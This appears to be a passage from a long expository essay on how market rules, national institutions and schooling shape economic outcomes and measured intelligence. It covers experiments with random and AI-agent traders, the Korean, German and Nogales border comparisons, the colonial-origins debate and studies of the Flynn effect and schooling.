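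Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that random traders' prices settle even in the original kind of market. The typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. They also object to Gode and Sunder calling the ban on losses "market discipline". A real exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than he has, but it has no information about what the good is worth to him, so traders have to refuse bad deals themselves.

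The second objection is persuasive and changes what the experiment means. The rise from 78.3 to 98.7 per cent came from giving the traders a little good sense. They needed very little under these rules, but they had to know exactly what each unit was worth to them, which a real firm may need engineers and accountants to work out.

People also do better than random traders in more complicated markets. Duffy describes an experiment in which sellers had to pay a large cost to take part. People traded less efficiently there than in an ordinary double auction, but still much more efficiently than random traders.

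### Markets made up of AI agents

With AI agents, researchers can change a market's rules and its traders separately. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of how markets work, concludes from the earlier experiments that market structure matters more than the sophistication of traders. Recent results with AI agents support only part of this conclusion.

Chupilkin gave agents based on four AI models the same eight values and costs, and had them trade under five sets of rules. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In posted-offer and posted-bid markets, one side names prices and the other side takes them or leaves them. In the double auction, each agent had one turn per period. In bilateral bargaining, agents met in random pairs. He ran ten markets of five periods for each combination of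 model and rules. The table shows efficiency in per cent:

| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

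Averaged across agents, scores range from 56 to 89 per cent depending on the trading rules, so the rules matter. Averaged across rules, they range from 57 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 81 for GPT-5, so the choice of trader matters nearly as much. No single set of rules was best for every agent. Gemini achieved everything possible in the call market but barely a third of that in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet did best in the double auction. The low scores in the double auction may partly reflect the limit of one turn, whereas Gode and Sunder's random traders could keep making new offers.

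*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents many more turns. It repeated Vernon Smith's auction with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, running each model ten times, with five rounds per run and up to 300 turns per round. GPT-5.4 reached 36 to 67 per cent efficiency, Gemini 3.1 Pro 58 to 83, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini 79 to 91. Even in the best of these markets, prices in the last round were about three times as widely spread as in Smith's original.

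The agents lost money by being too careful. They usually improved on the best offer by a single cent to keep as much profit as possible, and GPT-5.4 agents hardly ever traded until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. The round often ended first. Random traders don't hold out for the last cent, which may be why such simple programs did so well in Gode and Sunder's markets. Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to compare large and small models, but the results show that a more capable trader can make a market less efficient under rules that suit people.

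Galanis tested Hayek's idea that prices pool scattered knowledge. Three agents bet in turn on a yes-or-no question about a company's profits, whose answer depended on three facts. In the easiest version, each agent knew one fact, and the answer was yes if at least two facts were true. In the hardest, each agent knew two facts, and the answer was yes only if exactly two were true. All three were true, so the answer was no, but each agent had to infer the third fact from how the others bet.

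The trading rules were the same throughout, and in theory fully rational traders would always reach the right answer. In the first 1,772 markets, the typical final price gave the right answer a probability of nearly 1 in the two easiest versions, 0.73 in a harder one and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest. Teams of more capable models were less likely to be confidently wrong. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better in the three easier versions but still failed in the hardest. People also struggle with puzzles that require more than about two steps of reasoning about what others know.

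Simple rules can account for most of a market's performance when a buyer only has to know what a good is worth to him, but his own reasoning matters much more when he has to learn from the behaviour of others. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated market for a single asset. Prices moved closer to the asset's true value as AI agents replaced random traders, though how much closer depended on the model.

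### Is a market literally a computer?

People often describe markets as distributed computation, and some markets literally are. The call market is a short program that sorts bids from high to low and asks from low to high, then pairs them until the next bid is below the next ask. A double auction works on the same problem in pieces, with each trader supplying data that nobody else has. In both, an experimenter who knows all the traders' values can calculate the right answer and check how close the market came.

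For a whole economy, the description is closer to an analogy. There is no fixed set of inputs, because people discover new uses for things and acquire skills in response to prices. Nobody has a separate answer to check the result against. The market also solves a narrower problem than meeting people's needs, since a hungry man without money can't make a bid. Efficiency measures the total gain, and Sunder notes that it doesn't depend on who receives it. Whether or not we call the process intelligent, the analogy still supports Hayek's main point that people can coordinate through prices without any of them understanding the whole.

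### Where markets go wrong

The double auction that works so well for ordinary goods can produce bubbles when people trade something they can resell. Suppose an asset pays 10 on average in each of ten rounds and is then worthless. It is worth 100 at the start and 50 after five rounds. Duffy reports that in such experiments, inexperienced people often start by paying too little, then bid the price far above the asset's value, and the price crashes near the end. He and Utku Ünver produced similar bubbles with traders whose offers were nearly random but partly followed the previous round's average price.

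The choice of trader matters here too. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) compared 19 markets of people with markets of 20 identical AI agents, using six different models. According to Galanis, the people regularly produced bubbles, while the AI agents kept prices near the asset's real value. But he also cites a 2026 experiment in which some markets of AI agents produced bubbles, so the steadier prices may depend on the model and the set-up.

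Markets also can't account for things that have no price. A factory owner in nineteenth-century Britain paid for coal but not for the damage its smoke did to his neighbours' lungs, so he had no reason to burn less for their sake, even if the coal market worked well. To correct this, someone has to create a price or a rule, such as a tax on smoke or a right for the neighbours to sue.

Finally, markets depend on enforcement. In the laboratory, software holds traders to their offers. Elsewhere, a buyer might bid 150 for something he values at 50, win, and then refuse to pay. Large-scale trade among strangers therefore relies on the courts and the limits on rulers that North described.

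## What happens when similar populations live under different institutions?

Countries with reliable courts and limits on rulers tend to be richer. This doesn't prove that courts make people rich, because rich countries can also afford better courts, and their people might differ in some inherited way. A border that divides one people offers a better test. If families with the same ancestors end up under different governments and one side becomes much richer, inherited capacity can't explain the gap.

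Suppose that income per head, y, depends on a society's institutions (I), its people's inherited capacity (C) and everything else (X), such as farmland and foreign aid:

ln y = aI + bC + cX

The letters a, b and c stand for how much each factor matters. The gap between two societies is then:

ln (y₁ / y₂) = a(I₁ − I₂) + b(C₁ − C₂) + c(X₁ − X₂)

If both peoples have the same inherited capacity, the middle term is zero, however large b is. If everything else is the same too, only institutions can explain the gap.

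Similar populations under different institutions usually differ in other ways too. One side may have better soil or a more generous ally, and the border may follow an older boundary between regions that already differed. If the most educated people leave one side, those who stay no longer represent the original population. Free movement across the border for work and trade can also hide a real effect of institutions by making the two sides more alike.

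### North and South Korea

In 1945 American officials feared that the Soviet army would take all of Korea, so they suggested dividing it along the 38th parallel. Two states followed in 1948, with central planning in the North and markets in the South. South Korea's central bank estimates that average income in 2025 was 52.57 million won in the South, about 28 times the North's 1.87 million, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026).

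The northern figure is uncertain because North Korea publishes no credible accounts and the bank does not fully explain its method. *What do we know about poverty in North Korea?* (Crespo Cuaresma, Danylo and colleagues, 2020) estimates income from satellite measurements of the light from built-up areas at night, using the relationship between light and output in Chinese prefectures. Its estimate for 2018 was about $790 a head, less than half the CIA's estimate of $1,700 for 2015. But even if North Koreans earn twice as much as the central bank estimates, the gap is still 14-fold.

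The difference between North and South Korea is visible from orbit at night. In a photograph an astronaut took in January 2024, only two small clusters of light are easy to see in North Korea, which has about 26 million people, according to NASA's *The Korean Peninsula at Night* (2024). In an earlier picture, Pyongyang, a capital of about three million, was about as bright as a mid-size South Korean city, according to 38 North's *A Fresh Look at North Korea at Night* (2023).

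Height reflects food and health in childhood, and it is harder to misreport than income. *The biological standard of living of Korean men* (Schwekendiek, Jun and colleagues, 2023) puts the average at about 166 centimetres for men from the North and 172 for men in the South. Southern militiamen of the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries averaged about 168.

The northern figures come from refugees, who may have been hungrier than their neighbours, but that would not easily explain why the height gap depends on age. In 2004, according to The Asia Business Daily, an anthropologist at Seoul National University compared the heights of 2,384 refugees with those of South Koreans. Men in their sixties were about the same height, at 164.4 centimetres for the refugees and 164.1 for the southerners. Among men in their early twenties, the refugees were about six centimetres shorter. *Height and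 living standards in North Korea, 1930s–1980s* (Pak, Schwekendiek and Kim, 2011) used a larger sample and found that northerners born before the division were taller than southerners of the same age, while every later group was shorter, a reversal too quick to be genetic.

The income gap took longer to open. Schwekendiek and colleagues show that incomes in the North, under a planned economy, were similar to those in the South from 1950 to 1970, although by another estimate the South overtook it in the mid-to-late 1960s. The OECD working paper *North Korea* describes rapid industrialisation that faded after the mid-1960s, followed by decline as Soviet support ended. The North had also lost access to the fertile farmland of the south and later faced sanctions, while the South had American backing. The 28-fold gap therefore results from differences in institutions, allies and trade, and nobody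 can say how much of it came from any one rule.

The income gap between North and South Korea also measures only wealth, which is one part of power. The North's total income is 1.8 per cent of the South's, yet it has nuclear weapons and sent around 15,000 combat troops to support Russia against Ukraine. Its institutions do little to produce wealth, but they let its rulers spend a large share of the country's income on military force.

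### East and West Germany

Eastern and western Germany had similar incomes per head before the Second World War. The East got communist institutions after 1945, and by the time East Germany collapsed, its income per head was less than half of West Germany's. The East then got West German institutions in 1990.

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, explain why Germany's division is not a clean natural experiment. The border followed old provincial boundaries, and the regions on either side already differed. In 1925 blue-collar workers made up about 36 per cent of the labour force in the future West and 47 per cent in the future East. In December 1924 the Communists' share of the vote was about twice as high in the future East as in the future West. In 1936 eastern factories sold 84 per cent as much per employee as western ones.

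The occupation then made the East poorer before the East German state was founded. Reparations cost East Germans 1,065 Reichsmarks a head and West Germans 23. The Soviet Union also dismantled so many factories that by 1948 the East had 69 per cent of the industrial capital it had in 1936, while the West had more than it had in 1936.

About a fifth of the East's population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Some 61 per cent of these migrants had more than basic schooling, compared with 39 per cent of the West Germans they joined. Their departure could have lowered the East's average inherited capacity. If they would have scored five points above the original eastern average on an intelligence test, those who stayed would have averaged 1.25 points below it. This small change can't explain why the East caught up a good deal after 1990 without getting the migrants back.

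At unification, output in the five eastern states, excluding Berlin, was a third of the western level, according to the research institute DIW Berlin (2025). Röhl's *What has been achieved in Eastern Germany* puts it at 72 per cent now. New institutions and huge transfers of money from the West have thus closed a little over half of the gap. But the East has been stuck at just under 80 per cent for five years, according to a German Economic Institute study reported in Tageblatt's *Ostdeutschland holt wirtschaftlich seit fünf Jahren nicht mehr auf* (2026). This figure is higher than 72 per cent because it includes Berlin.

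East and West have had the same laws for 36 years, so differences in law can't directly explain the remaining gap. Röhl blames an ageing and shrinking population, a lack of big companies with their own research departments, and too few large cities where new technology firms might start. Shared rules may even have slowed the East down. Euronews (2026) points out that national wage bargaining makes it hard for eastern firms to compete through lower wages, as Polish firms could.

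### Two towns called Nogales

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson open *Why Nations Fail* (2012) by comparing Nogales, Arizona, with Nogales, Sonora, the Mexican town across the border fence. The climate is the same, and many families on both sides have the same Mexican ancestors. When they wrote, the average household on the American side earned about $30,000 a year, roughly three times as much as one on the Mexican side. Most adults in the American town had finished high school, while most in the Mexican town had not.

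Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the difference to the two countries' institutions, and it is hard to think of a geographical explanation when the two neighbourhoods are within walking distance of each other. But both towns grew up after the United States bought the northern side in the 1850s, so the fence, unlike the border in Korea, did not divide an existing community. Most residents therefore descend from people who chose to move there or could get permission to. The American town also receives federal money for schools and roads.

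The threefold gap probably understates the effect of national institutions. Nogales, Arizona, is poor by American standards, while Nogales, Sonora, is prosperous by Mexican standards because foreign companies build factories there to supply the American market. Each town's economy depends on the other's, whereas almost nothing crosses the border between the Koreas.

### The Māori and the Moriori

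Two peoples with recent common ancestors came into conflict over land in 1835, and only one of them fought. Polynesians settled New Zealand in about the thirteenth century. Around 1500 some of their descendants sailed about 800 kilometres east to the Chatham Islands and became the Moriori. The islands were too cold for Polynesian crops, so the Moriori lived on seals, fish and birds, and their population never rose much above 2,000. *Moriori* (2005), an entry by Denise Davis and Māui Solomon in the encyclopedia Te Ara, describes a law against killing that was credited to an ancestor named Nunuku. Men who quarrelled could fight with sticks, but had to stop as soon as one of them bled.

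In November and December 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship with guns, clubs and axes. Moriori men met to discuss how to respond. Some of the younger ones wanted to fight, but the elders held that Nunuku's law was binding, and the men decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The Māori attacked before the offer was made. They killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left, after years of killing, forced labour, disease and despair.

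The two peoples had lived apart for only a dozen or so generations, so a difference in inherited capacity is a very unlikely explanation. The remaining explanations are numbers, weapons and political organisation.

The Moriori lost even though they outnumbered the Māori invaders by nearly two to one. Population size mattered indirectly, because New Zealand had perhaps 100,000 Māori, enough for many rival tribes to fight one another for centuries and to attract European traders. The Moriori, like the Tasmanians, had been too few and too isolated to sustain such rivalries or attract traders.

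Neither people had invented the guns, which came from those traders. Muskets were already changing the balance of power among Māori. Some years before, tribes with more of them had helped drive Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama out of their homeland in Taranaki. Guns would have given the invaders a large advantage in a battle, but no battle took place.

The Māori tribes had war leaders and long practice in fighting together. The Moriori could also act together. Men from different parts of the islands met, argued, reached a decision and kept to it. But they had no institution for fighting a war, because Nunuku's law existed to prevent it. The law had served them well on small islands where a feud might have killed everyone, and it explains why nobody resisted. Resistance might still have failed against guns. Jared Diamond, who made the story famous in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), traces both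 the Māori's weapons and their organisation to geography, since farming could support a dense population in northern New Zealand but not on the Chathams.

### Did deadly climates lead to bad institutions?

Every case has peculiarities, so economists have looked for patterns across many countries. The best-known attempt is *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), in which Acemoglu, Robinson and the economist Simon Johnson compared 64 former colonies. They argued that Europeans settled in large numbers where they could expect to survive, and set up courts and property rights for themselves. Where malaria and yellow fever killed most newcomers, a few officials stayed to extract gold, crops or labour. Later governments largely kept the institutions they inherited.

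If this is right, death rates among early soldiers, sailors and clergy can serve as an "instrument": something that affects institutions but has no other effect on income today. The rates varied enormously. Around nine soldiers in every 1,000 died each year in New Zealand, and about 2,000 in Nigeria. (The rate can exceed 1,000 because armies replaced the dead, and the replacements died too.)

Acemoglu and colleagues measured institutions on a ten-point scale of how safe investors were from having their property seized. The calculation has three steps:

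1. When the natural logarithm of the death rate is one unit higher, protection is 0.61 points lower.
2. The logarithm of income per head is also about 0.57 lower.
3. If the deaths affect income only through protection, one point of protection is worth 0.57 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.94.

An increase of 0.94 in the natural logarithm of income means income is about 2.6 times as high. On this estimate, differences in institutions could explain most of the income gap between rich and poor former colonies.

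David Albouy challenged the death rates in a 2012 comment. Only 28 of the 64 countries had their own figures, and Acemoglu and colleagues had assigned the other 36 a rate from elsewhere. They had also mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with those for soldiers on campaign, who die faster, and for forced labourers. When Albouy corrected for these problems, the link between deaths and protection became weak. The calculation divides by the 0.61 from the first step, so if the true value might be zero, the answer could be almost anything.

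In their reply, Acemoglu and colleagues agreed that a few extremely high rates were a concern. When they capped all rates at 250 per 1,000, the link became stronger. They objected that Albouy's approach threw out almost 60 per cent of the sample, including all of Latin America, even though there is good evidence on European deaths there. They also rejected his way of deciding which soldiers had been on campaign.

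The general pattern probably survives, since capping the death rates makes the result much less dependent on the most doubtful figures, but the precise estimate of 0.94 deserves little trust. More accurate death rates wouldn't settle the matter, because the third step assumes that settlers changed a country's future only through the institutions they set up, and they also brought skills.

### Forced labour in Peru

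Melissa Dell compared neighbours instead of whole countries. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government of Peru required more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica, under a system called the *mita*. Only villages on one side of a boundary had to send men.

In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Dell studied a stretch of the boundary where altitude and the ethnic make-up of the population were much the same on both sides. She used regression discontinuity, a method for detecting sudden jumps at a boundary. Soil and rainfall tend to change gradually, so a jump in living standards exactly at the boundary probably comes from the *mita*. Dell found that almost two hundred years after the *mita* ended, households just inside the boundary consumed about 25 per cent less than those just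 outside, and stunted growth was about six percentage points more common among their children.

Dell argues that the *mita* still makes people poorer after its abolition because the government had kept large landowners out of the *mita* districts to avoid competing with them for workers. Landowners elsewhere exploited their labourers too, but they had secure property and enough influence to get roads built. Districts inside the boundary still have fewer roads, and more of their farmers grow food only for themselves. Some people also fled the districts to escape the mines, so part of the effect may come from differences between those who left and those who stayed.

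### Peoples divided by African borders

The colonial borders of Africa cut through the homelands of more than 200 ethnic groups. In *National Institutions and Subnational Development in Africa* (2014), Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou used these borders for a test much like the Korean one, comparing night lights in parts of the same group's homeland that lay in different countries. If national institutions matter as much as they seem to in Korea, the part in the better-governed country should be brighter.

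When a national border divides similar people, differences in national institutions make little difference on average. They matter mainly near the capital. Far from it, governments enforce few of their laws, and villagers in either country may take a land dispute to a local chief. Douglass North counted enforcement as part of an institution, so by his definition people on both sides of such a border may have nearly the same institutions. Many also cross it freely to trade or visit relatives. In North Korea, by contrast, the government controls every village and guards the border.

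An earlier study by the same two economists, *Pre-colonial Ethnic Institutions and Contemporary African Development* (2013), supports this explanation. The homelands of peoples who had centralised chiefdoms or kingdoms before colonisation are brighter at night today than those of other groups, even within the same country. Night lights are a crude measure in very poor areas, where whole districts may look dark, so the economists could have missed small effects of national institutions. Still, the result suggests that a country's written laws may not be the rules people live by.

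### Rules or skills?

The settlers who founded colonies in healthy places could read, keep accounts and run a farm or a business. These skills may have made their descendants rich, with good institutions coming afterwards, as Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta and colleagues argued in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004). They showed that settler death rates predict both schooling and institutions, and that schooling explains income better than institutions do when both are included in the same analysis.

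Glaeser and colleagues also objected to the usual measures of institutions. A dictator who chooses to respect property scores highly for protecting property rights, although nothing prevents him from changing his policy. South Korea was a dictatorship for much of the time it was overtaking the North. They concluded that its rulers chose good policies and that secure limits on government came later, once people were richer and better educated. On this view, the Korean comparison is evidence for the effect of policy, not of lasting rules.

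In *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development* (2014), Acemoglu, Robinson and Francisco Gallego responded to studies like Glaeser's, which imply that schooling raises a country's income four or five times as much as it raises an individual's wages, which is hard to believe. When they looked only at differences in schooling that had historical causes, such as where Protestant missionaries had worked, the estimated effect of schooling fell to about the size of its effect on wages, and the effect of institutions remained.

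Other evidence for skills comes from tracing where people's ancestors lived. Louis Putterman and David Weil, in *Post-1500 Population Flows and the Long-Run Determinants of Economic Growth and Inequality* (2010), estimated what share of each country's present population descends from people who lived in each part of the world in 1500. If 60 per cent of a country's ancestors came from a region with 1,000 years of organised government and 40 per cent from one with 200, its adjusted history is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 200 = 680 years, regardless of the history of its own territory. These adjusted histories predict present income much better than the histories of the territories do.

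Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong found a similar pattern for technology in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010). Regions that used more of the available techniques in 1500 tend to be richer today. The link is stronger when technology in 1500 is measured where the ancestors of today's population lived. Comin, Easterly and Gong suggest that techniques build on one another, so people who already know many can adopt the next one more easily.

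These studies show that people bring something important with them when they move, but not what it is. Settlers brought laws as well as skills, and they often took other people's land. Parents also pass on genes, and a correlation with ancestry can't separate the effects of genes from the effects of what parents teach. But a mainly genetic explanation is hard to believe, because North and South Koreans have the same ancestors and now differ 28-fold in income.

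Germany helps us compare the effects of skills and rules. In 1991 labour productivity in the East, including West Berlin, was nearly half the national average, and it has since risen to nearly 90 per cent, according to Gornig (2025), in *Productivity*. Many of the same workers became far more productive once they had modern equipment and different rules, so a lack of skill can't have been their main obstacle. But the remaining gap suggests that a region can't quickly acquire the experienced managers, research teams and business contacts it has lacked for forty years. Different rules seem able to open a very large gap within two generations, but accumulated knowledge better explains why differences last after the rules have become the same.

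### If one side had been more able

None of these comparisons measures how much inherited capacity matters. In the equation for the income gap, b is the effect of inherited capacity, but it is multiplied by the difference in capacity between the two populations, which is roughly zero. The gap between the Koreas would therefore be 28-fold whether inherited capacity had no effect on income or a small rise in it made a society ten times richer.

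To estimate b, researchers would need two populations with the same institutions and a known difference in inherited capacity. There is no such pair in the historical record, and the changes that geneticists have inferred from ancient DNA are too small and too uncertain to use instead. The conquest of the Chathams can't provide an estimate either, because the Māori won with guns and a readiness to kill, against people who were about as clever as they were. Their victory doesn't show how they would have fared against an enemy who had the same guns and was much better at planning.

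## Do schools and other institutions raise measured intelligence?

North and South Koreans have the same ancestors but have had different schooling, and schooling may change how well people think. If schools improve developed cognition, human minds could have changed while human brains stayed nearly the same. The claim that human intelligence hasn't changed would then be false where "intelligence" means developed cognition.

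### A century of rising scores

Psychologists set the average score on an intelligence test at 100, based on a sample of the public. Every decade or two they publish a new version and reset the average to 100, so the published average doesn't show whether people have become better or worse at the test. Researchers can detect such changes by giving the same people an old version and a new one, or by giving the same test to people born at different times. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn used both methods and found that people in many countries were getting more answers right than earlier generations had, a rise now known as the Flynn effect.

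*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to one group of 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, whom psychologists tested between 1957 and 1999. Children born a decade later scored about three points higher on average. Scores fell by about 11 points over two switches to newer versions of the test, because each new version compared the children with a more recent and higher-scoring public.

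The rise also occurred outside Louisville. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from 271 samples in 31 countries, with almost four million participants, from 1909 to 2013. It separated tests of "fluid" ability, such as finding the next shape in a pattern, from tests of "crystallized" ability, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. The table gives the paper's yearly gains and what they would total over 104 years at a steady rate.

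| Type of test | Points gained per year | Points over 104 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.41 | 43 |
| Spatial | 0.30 | 31 |
| Full test | 0.28 | 29 |
| Crystallized | 0.21 | 22 |

Some countries gained much faster than others, at up to 7 or 8 points a decade, according to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*.

Genetic change can't explain a rise this fast. Even on the high reading of the ancient DNA evidence, natural selection added only about 11 points in ten thousand years. Something in people's surroundings must have raised the scores. The usual explanations are better schooling, better nutrition around birth and better medical care, all of which depend partly on institutions.

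Intelligence probably rose less than the scores did. Taken literally, a gain of 29 points means that the average person of 1909 would score 71 today, and nearly half the population would score below 70, a level psychologists have long used as one sign of intellectual disability. Yet these people ran railways, banks and armies. Either the tests fail to measure much of what people in 1909 could do, or people have become better at tests in ways that matter less elsewhere.

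### Why did scores stop rising in some countries?

The gains have weakened since the 1980s. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* lists Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States among the countries where scores have stagnated or fallen. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that scores in Norway rose until the mid-1990s, when conscripts' results in arithmetic and vocabulary began to drop sharply. In Austria, however, scores rose on every part of a standard test between 2005 and 2018, as Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) report in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*.

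Some researchers thought the decline might be genetic, because people with lower scores were having more children. Others suspected immigration. Both explanations depend on a change in which families children come from, so researchers can test them by comparing brothers.

Suppose every son in one family scores 110 and every son in another scores 90. If each family has two sons, the average is 100. If the second family later has three sons for every one in the first, the average drops to 95, even though no younger brother scores lower than his older brother. But if schools or habits have worsened, younger brothers will score lower than older ones in both families.

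Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, made this comparison with test scores from Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. They found the rise, turning point and decline in scores all within families. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*, they conclude that any genetic effects over the period were negligible. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, since brothers born years apart may have had different teachers, entertainment and health care.

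The decline may also be limited mainly to particular skills. Norway's armed forces have used the same test since 1954, with sections on patterns of figures, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) traced the decline mainly to the sections with words and numbers, and found that it did not reflect a fall in general ability. Young men who have always had a calculator may get less practice at arithmetic, and some of the test's words have gone out of fashion.

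### Three ways to isolate the effect of school

People who stay at school longer get higher scores on intelligence tests, but this doesn't show that school raises scores, because children who find tests easy are also more likely to stay. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 28 studies, covering more than 600,000 people, that used three designs to try to separate the effect of schooling from this difference between children.

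One design compares people who had the same score before their schooling diverged. If two girls score 105 at age 12, and one leaves school at 16 while the other goes to university, a gap between their scores at 50 is unlikely to come from ability they already had at 12. But a single test is an imperfect measure, and the girl who stayed on may have had strengths it missed.

Another approach uses laws that raise the school leaving age. Some children who would otherwise have left then stay at school because of when and where they were born, not because they are clever. The results apply best to children like these and may be a poor guide to the value of a fourth year at university.

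The last design uses the cutoff date for starting school. If children born by 31 December start this year and those born on 1 January wait until next year, two children born a day apart will be almost the same age but differ by a whole year of schooling. Few children are born exactly at the cutoff, so researchers plot scores against age within each school year, extend the two lines to the cutoff and measure the jump between them. Dell used the same method at the boundary of the forced-labour districts in Peru. In an Israeli study of more than 12,000 children, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age.

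Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also estimated what each design would show without this bias:

| Design | Points per extra year of school | Corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Same earlier score | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Change in the law | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| School starting date | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The estimates averaged 3.4 points, which probably overstates the lasting gain. Most came from studies using the starting-date design, which test children of about ten soon after the lessons, often on reading, arithmetic or other things that schools teach directly. On those subjects the gain was 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no starting-date study that tested the same effect in adults. Studies using the other two designs mostly tested adults, many in middle or old age, and still found a gain.

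Nobody has shown that the gains from each year of school add up. If they did, and each year added two points, ten more years would add 20, about two-thirds of the Flynn effect over 104 years. But the first years, when children learn to read and count, may well add more than the later ones. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also knew of no study that had tested whether the points people gain from schooling make them healthier or better at their jobs, as higher scores in general seem to.

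### Two more years of school in Norway

One of the best studies of a change in schooling law comes from Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Each municipality made the change when its plan was ready, so for several years boys of the same age had to stay at school in some municipalities but could leave in others. Nearly all of them took the army's intelligence test at about 19. Brinch and Galloway's *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* uses the results of 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958.

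The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the average score rises from 100 to 100.8 in a town that adopts the reform, and from 100 to 100.2 over the same years in a town that has not yet adopted it. The second town shows how much scores would have risen without the reform, so the reform added 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points.

That is also the real estimate. It looks small because most boys were already staying beyond the seventh year, so the reform raised average schooling by only 0.163 years. Dividing one effect by the other gives the gain for a full year:

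0.603 ÷ 0.163 = 3.7 points

The margin of error runs from about 1.9 to 5.5 points per year of schooling. A simple comparison of men with more and less schooling gives 5.1 points per year, so on these figures more than a quarter of that difference comes from abler boys staying in school longer.

Brinch and Galloway then looked for signs that something else had raised the scores. They found no clear effect when they pretended that each municipality had adopted the reform two years earlier or later than it really had. They also didn't find that families had moved to get their sons into the new schools or to avoid them. But they couldn't separate the effect of longer schooling from the effect of its content. The reform also gave every municipality the same academic curriculum, so a better eighth year may account for some of the gain.

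Scores in Norway rose by about 1.6 points over these nine years of births. The reform, a single law, caused 0.6 points of that rise, more than a third of the Flynn effect among these men. This is the most direct evidence linking the Flynn effect to an institution, but it covers only men from one country, born within nine years.

### Children who have never been to school

All these studies compare people who had some schooling with people who had more. To find out what going to school at all does, researchers have to work in places where some children never go.

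In an early study, the psychologists Michael Cole and John Gay gave Kpelle farmers in West Africa a few cards that differed in the shape, colour and number of the figures on them. All the farmers could sort the cards one way, for example by colour. When Cole and Gay asked them to sort the cards a second way, 35 per cent did not, even with explanations and unlimited time, and 84 per cent did not find a third. Children in industrial countries can usually re-sort such cards by the age of five.

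Psychologists use tasks like this to measure "executive function", the ability to control one's attention and behaviour, for instance by switching to a new rule or holding information in mind. Most had assumed it develops in much the same way everywhere. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, tested this assumption with 283 children and teenagers. Some lived in Britain, and others were Tsimane in Bolivia, whose teachers often didn't share a language with them. The rest came from closely related peoples in the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola, where some children attended good schools and others had never been to school.

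In one task, the children sorted cards by colour and then had to switch to sorting by shape. Almost all the British children over five could switch. Among children over ten, none of the British and one of 41 schooled Kunene children kept sorting by colour, compared with six of 31 Tsimane and seven of 20 unschooled Kunene children. In a second task, the children repeated lists of unrelated words. Although the British children were younger on average, 27 of the 76 repeated more than four words, compared with seven of the other 207 children. All the British children and 91 per cent of the schooled Kunene children could repeat at least two words in reverse order, but far fewer of the others could.

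If these tasks measured a universal ability, a third of the unschooled Kunene children over ten would have less self-control than a British five-year-old. Kroupin and colleagues consider this absurd, because ten-year-olds there look after livestock and younger siblings, and fetch food and firewood. They conclude that the tasks partly measure skills that children learn at school, such as following an arbitrary rule about things that don't matter to them.

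Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues argue in *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement* (2026) that the results mainly show that tests from Western countries don't work elsewhere. On this view, a child who does badly at an unfamiliar game with a stranger may have excellent self-control that the game fails to detect. Kroupin's team answers in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum* (2026) that school is full of unfamiliar and arbitrary demands, so a task that resembles them measures something real. A reanalysis by the psychologist Jesse Niebaum supports this, since children who did better at the tasks also did better in mathematics and reading.

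The two sides agree that the scores are a poor guide to what unschooled children can do in their own surroundings. Kroupin and colleagues even cite a study with less arbitrary tasks in which mostly unschooled adults were more flexible than schooled Westerners.

The comparison within Kunene is the most useful for judging the effect of schooling, because both groups come from the same peoples and live in similar surroundings. But children weren't assigned to school at random. Parents may have sent the ones who seemed most suited to it, so the study can't isolate the effect of schooling as well as the Norwegian reform did.

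### What reading does to the brain

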